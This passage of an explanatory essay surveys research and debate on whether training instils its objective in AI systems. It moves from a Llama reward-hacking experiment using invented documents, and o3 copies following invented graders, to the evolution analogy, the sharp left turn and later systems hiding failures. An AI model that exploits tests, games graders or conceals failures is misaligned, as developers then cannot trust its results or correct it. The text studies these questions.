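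Jose and Stastny tested whether they could give a model the same explanation before training instead of during it. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described exploiting tests as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model seemed convinced, as it defended this view in debates and approved of its own exploits. Yet after it learned to exploit tests, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents or instructions. If the documents made no difference, the chance that those four runs would have the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

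Some of the difference on one test existed before the reinforcement learning began, but the overall difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They think documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. In a separate experiment, they used documents to link exploiting tests with particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to exploit tests adopted those opinions.

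The same problem could affect the o3 experiments, which also relied on invented documents. It is less of a problem there because Højmark and colleagues measured the documents' immediate effect on the model's behaviour, not their effect on what it learned from later training. Jose and Stastny's result is more discouraging for developers who hope to control what a model learns by first shaping its beliefs, because asking the model in that study about those beliefs would have suggested that the documents had worked.

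## What does human evolution show about the goals of trained AI systems?

Experiments can test what today's models pursue, but many people worry more about systems that nobody has built yet. They often argue from human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced human beings, who mostly don't care how widely their genes spread.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known recent version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* presents the argument as a warning to anyone who expects to get friendly AI systems by continually selecting those that respond in a friendly way.

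### The argument

1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread.
2. Genes that gave our ancestors useful drives, such as desires for sweet food, sex and status, spread more than others.
3. In our ancestors' surroundings, acting on these drives usually led to more surviving descendants.
4. People later invented ways to satisfy the drives without that result, such as artificial sweeteners and contraception.
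5. People now understand how genes spread, and most still don't make it their aim.
6. Training also favours whatever inner drives produce good results, so training a system on an objective need not produce a system that wants that objective.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until technology made Oreos and Doritos possible. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them then became a big one. Yudkowsky and Soares also think such outcomes are hard to foresee. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as saying that nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception.

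In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) suggests a test for people who say they care about their genes: would they give up their enjoyment of everything they see if it increased their inclusive fitness? Most would refuse, for reasons unrelated to how many descendants they expected to have. Soares considers the reply that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, because selection would already have made it. Even if this is true, it shows only that human drives are effective at increasing fitness, not that people want to increase it.

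### What has to carry over

The argument doesn't require selection to have had a goal. A standard is enough, as long as the resulting minds can fail to adopt it. But for the same thing to happen in AI training, several conditions have to hold:

- Different drives can produce equally good results during training.
- Training doesn't reliably favour the drive that matches its objective.
- Circumstances later change so that the drives and the objective come apart.
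- Nobody corrects the difference before it matters.

CoinRun met most of these conditions on a small scale, because running to the right and seeking the coin earned the same reward until the researchers moved the coin. The objections to the evolutionary argument mostly concern whether training favours the matching drive and whether developers can correct mistakes in time.

### Was fitness ever the target?

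Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the argument's starting point. Suppose a breeder who likes light moths has 100 moths, and one gene with a light and a dark version affects their colour. Judging by eye, the breeder chooses all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the original 120 light copies become 5,400 and the original 80 dark copies become 2,600, so the light version's fitness is 45 and the dark version's is 32.5.

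These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths. Whatever she chose would have had high fitness, so it would be odd to say that she was aiming for high fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of this. It compares four definitions of fitness, argues that each can measure the intensity of selection, and says this is why the basic theory of evolution doesn't need the word "fitness".

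Sotala adds that the traits selection favours keep changing and sometimes reverse. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote. Once they have killed their rivals, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With no toxin around, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither replace the antidote-only ones. The toxin then becomes useful again. An AI developer who wants a model to classify pictures doesn't keep reversing the criterion like this, so Sotala expects AI systems to be more likely than evolved creatures to do what they were selected for.

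One commenter on Sotala's post replied that the favoured traits don't change at random. The breeder picks a colour, and her choice determines fitness. In nature, the favoured colour is whichever one helps moths survive and reproduce in sooty or clean air. This seems right, because reproductive success is the part of the standard that stays the same when the favoured colour changes.

Sotala also claims that humans still want what they evolved to want. People were selected to care for their children, and most do. People have always limited the size of their families, so contraception isn't a sudden break. Sotala cites *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide during one period of fieldwork. Farmers wanted more children because children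 could work. If modern life is more like foraging than farming, as Hanson has suggested, people today may be limiting their families in response to conditions like those foragers faced.

Limiting births can increase the number of descendants who survive, for example when parents on the move can carry only one small child. So infanticide among foragers doesn't show a departure from fitness, and neither does contraception by itself. Clearer evidence is that many people who could easily raise five children choose to have one or none. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that most people care more about children and family than about passing on genes. If AI systems cared about kindness only in the way people care about passing on genes, they expect that the systems would eventually pursue a pointless shadow of what people mean by kindness.

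Sotala's claim is also less reassuring than it sounds. If "what it was selected for" means whichever drive earned reward in training, a trained system will nearly always pursue it, but that drive may not be what the developer wanted. One could say that the CoinRun agent still pursued what training had selected it to pursue, which was moving right. The reward in CoinRun was fixed, so a constant standard doesn't prevent this mismatch.

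In the discussion of the post, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument. The weaker version is that, in new conditions, a drive may have different consequences from those that led to its selection. Sotala accepts this. The stronger version is that human history gives strong reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable. Sotala rejects this because people still do most of the things they used to do. The commenter thought the argument needed only the weaker version. Old drives can produce new behaviour. For example, curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but only recently could people act on them by eradicating smallpox.

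### The genome and the brain

The researcher Quintin Pope thinks the argument compares training with the wrong process. Natural selection acts on genes, which help build a brain and determine how it learns. The brain then learns from experience. Gradient descent changes a model's parameters directly, so it may be closer to how a person learns during their lifetime.

| | Evolution | Learning in a lifetime | Training a model |
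|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Parameters |
| What guides the changes | Differences in reproduction | Rewards and errors in prediction | Loss or reward |
| What sets the standard | Surroundings, including other organisms | Mostly genes and experience | Developers |
| What lasts | Genes that pass to offspring | What people teach others | Whatever the developers keep |

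The human genome is far too small to specify everything a brain learns. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's web pages, puts it at three billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much.

Evolution also had no way to correct what a person learned. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection slightly changes the mix of genes once. By his estimate, even if culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope thinks this difference explains why human abilities grew so suddenly.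 The "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a similar leap in AI, in which a system's abilities outgrow whatever kept its behaviour acceptable. Pope sees no comparable imbalance in AI training, so he thinks human evolution provides no evidence that AI will make such a leap.

Pope also denies that modern humans are like a trained system in a new environment. Their brains learn among supermarkets and pharmacies from the start, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as the products of separate training runs. This argument works well for complex habits, such as planning a career before having children. It works less well for the enjoyment of ice cream, because an adult who had never seen ice cream would probably like it at the first taste. And although each brain is new, the genes that shape its drives are mostly old. Selection shaped those genes in one environment, and they now operate in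 another.

A summary of his longer criticisms, *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, adds that selection couldn't act against a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream. Developers can penalise a model for unwanted behaviour, but only in response to temptations that come up in training, and the argument is about temptations that appear only after training.

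Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of Pope's comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that selection was limited to simple solutions because the genome was small. A few genes could make people seem friendly by making them genuinely friendly, but no genome could hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of separate conversational patterns, so real friendliness and honesty are less necessary. Their page *Human Values Are Contingent* similarly describes friendship as a distant result of our ancestors' need for allies.

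This is a reason to doubt that AI systems will share human values, but it doesn't show what values they will have instead. A network that can store many special cases may also be less likely to develop a single goal of its own, and could instead end up with a collection of habits that are neither friendly nor scheming.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, prefers to compare training with evolution rather than with learning, partly because training and evolution match mathematically under certain assumptions. A model also learns from its prompt without any change to its parameters, which looks more like how a person learns. Both comparisons may be partly right, since training shapes the model's behaviour directly and also shapes how it learns from a prompt.

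Learning within a lifetime can also produce goals that don't match the reward signal. The brain's reward system responds strongly to heroin, yet many people refuse to try it because they care about their families or their work. They have learned to value things other than the reward signal. That is good for them, but a developer who wanted an AI system to value exactly what its reward measured would have failed if the system learned other values in the same way.

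### Eight billion humans

Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are a success by the standard of natural selection. He puts our success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out. But the absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because we would also find none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build.

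The main reply is that natural selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the population shrinks, as it favoured the defectors over the cooperators. By this measure, people do much worse than they could. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would be eager to donate sperm, but few men are.

One commenter on Cannell's post objected that a gene could then score perfectly by spreading to everyone while cutting a population from a million to ten. Selection within a species can work that way. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species. The commenter replied that most selection takes place among genes within a species, and that one can't declare after the fact that whatever a search produced was its target.

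Cannell's argument has a better point behind it, which a commenter made on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue about the same question. The commenter observed that human genes have been copied a great many times without producing people who want to copy them. A developer might likewise get good results from a system that doesn't care about the training objective, just as a bottle cap keeps water in without wanting to. The important question is whether the results last when circumstances change.

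For humans, this is uncertain. Another commenter on Cannell's post put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 usually given for a stable population. Where birth rates are low, selection should gradually favour people who want more children, but culture and technology may change faster than genes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that parents might one day have children without DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that selection doesn't depend on a particular molecule, because a gene in the relevant sense is a unit of heredity. Selection's standard would still be met if the children inherited the same information in another form, but not if their parents designed them from scratch.

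### What developers can do that evolution could not

*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares training with dog breeding because developers can examine a model, change its data and train it again. Breeders choose dogs' living conditions and which dogs reproduce, much as developers choose the text and tasks that a model learns from. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. According to the critique, however, dogs are only mildly reassuring, because a superintelligent dog might replace its owner with something better at playing with dogs.

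It also describes a difference that seems more important. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't strengthen a desire for it. A language model may already understand what its developers want, and further training could link this understanding to its behaviour. For example, models can learn to recognise that a distressed user holds an irrational belief and gently steer the user away from it.

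But a model can understand a goal without having it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. A model that understands its developers' wishes also understands tests and scores, so training may strengthen the wrong concept. The copies of o3 that followed invented graders suggest that this can happen. This difference from evolution therefore makes it easier for a model to adopt the intended aim as its goal, but also easier to adopt the score.

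Retraining helps only if developers notice the problem in time. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work. One commenter on the review was more hopeful, because developers can learn from each generation of models and add what is missing before training the next. The reply was that this is like arguing that no sharp left turn will ever happen because none has happened yet. That reply is too harsh, since practice at correcting small failures should be useful. But it is much less useful if a later system can hide its failures or do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

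### Possible or likely?

A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, calls human evolution our only example of an outer process of optimisation producing general intelligence. That one example is enough to show that a local process can produce capable minds that understand its standard and don't adopt it, and none of the objections refutes this. Simpler animals provide many more examples of drives that depart from the standard. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest horizon, which used to lead them to the sea and now sometimes leads them to street lamps. But turtles don't understand the standard, so they aren't evidence of what happens in animals that do.

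One example is much weaker evidence of how likely the same outcome is in AI training. Suppose someone initially thinks such departures are equally likely to happen in 90 per cent of cases or in 10 per cent. If humans were a fair sample of the relevant cases, seeing one departure would raise the probability of the 90 per cent hypothesis from 50 to 90 per cent. But suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that evolution is relevant to AI training, and that if it isn't, humans had a 50 per cent chance of departing from fitness under either hypothesis. The probability then rises only to 70 per cent.

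Pope would say that evolution is irrelevant, because we know why humans turned out as they did and those causes are absent from AI training. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection is fair, because we may have misidentified the causes, and different causes can have the same effect. But each difference between evolution and training is a reason to give the human case less weight, and some of the differences are large.

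A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* prefers lifetime learning to evolution as a comparison for AI training, and prefers experiments on language models to both. Researchers can repeat such experiments with different data, rewards and models, and count how often a system departs from its objective, which they can't do with human evolution. The experiments so far have found departures in some conditions and not in others, so they support neither the view that training reliably instils its objective nor the view that it almost never does.
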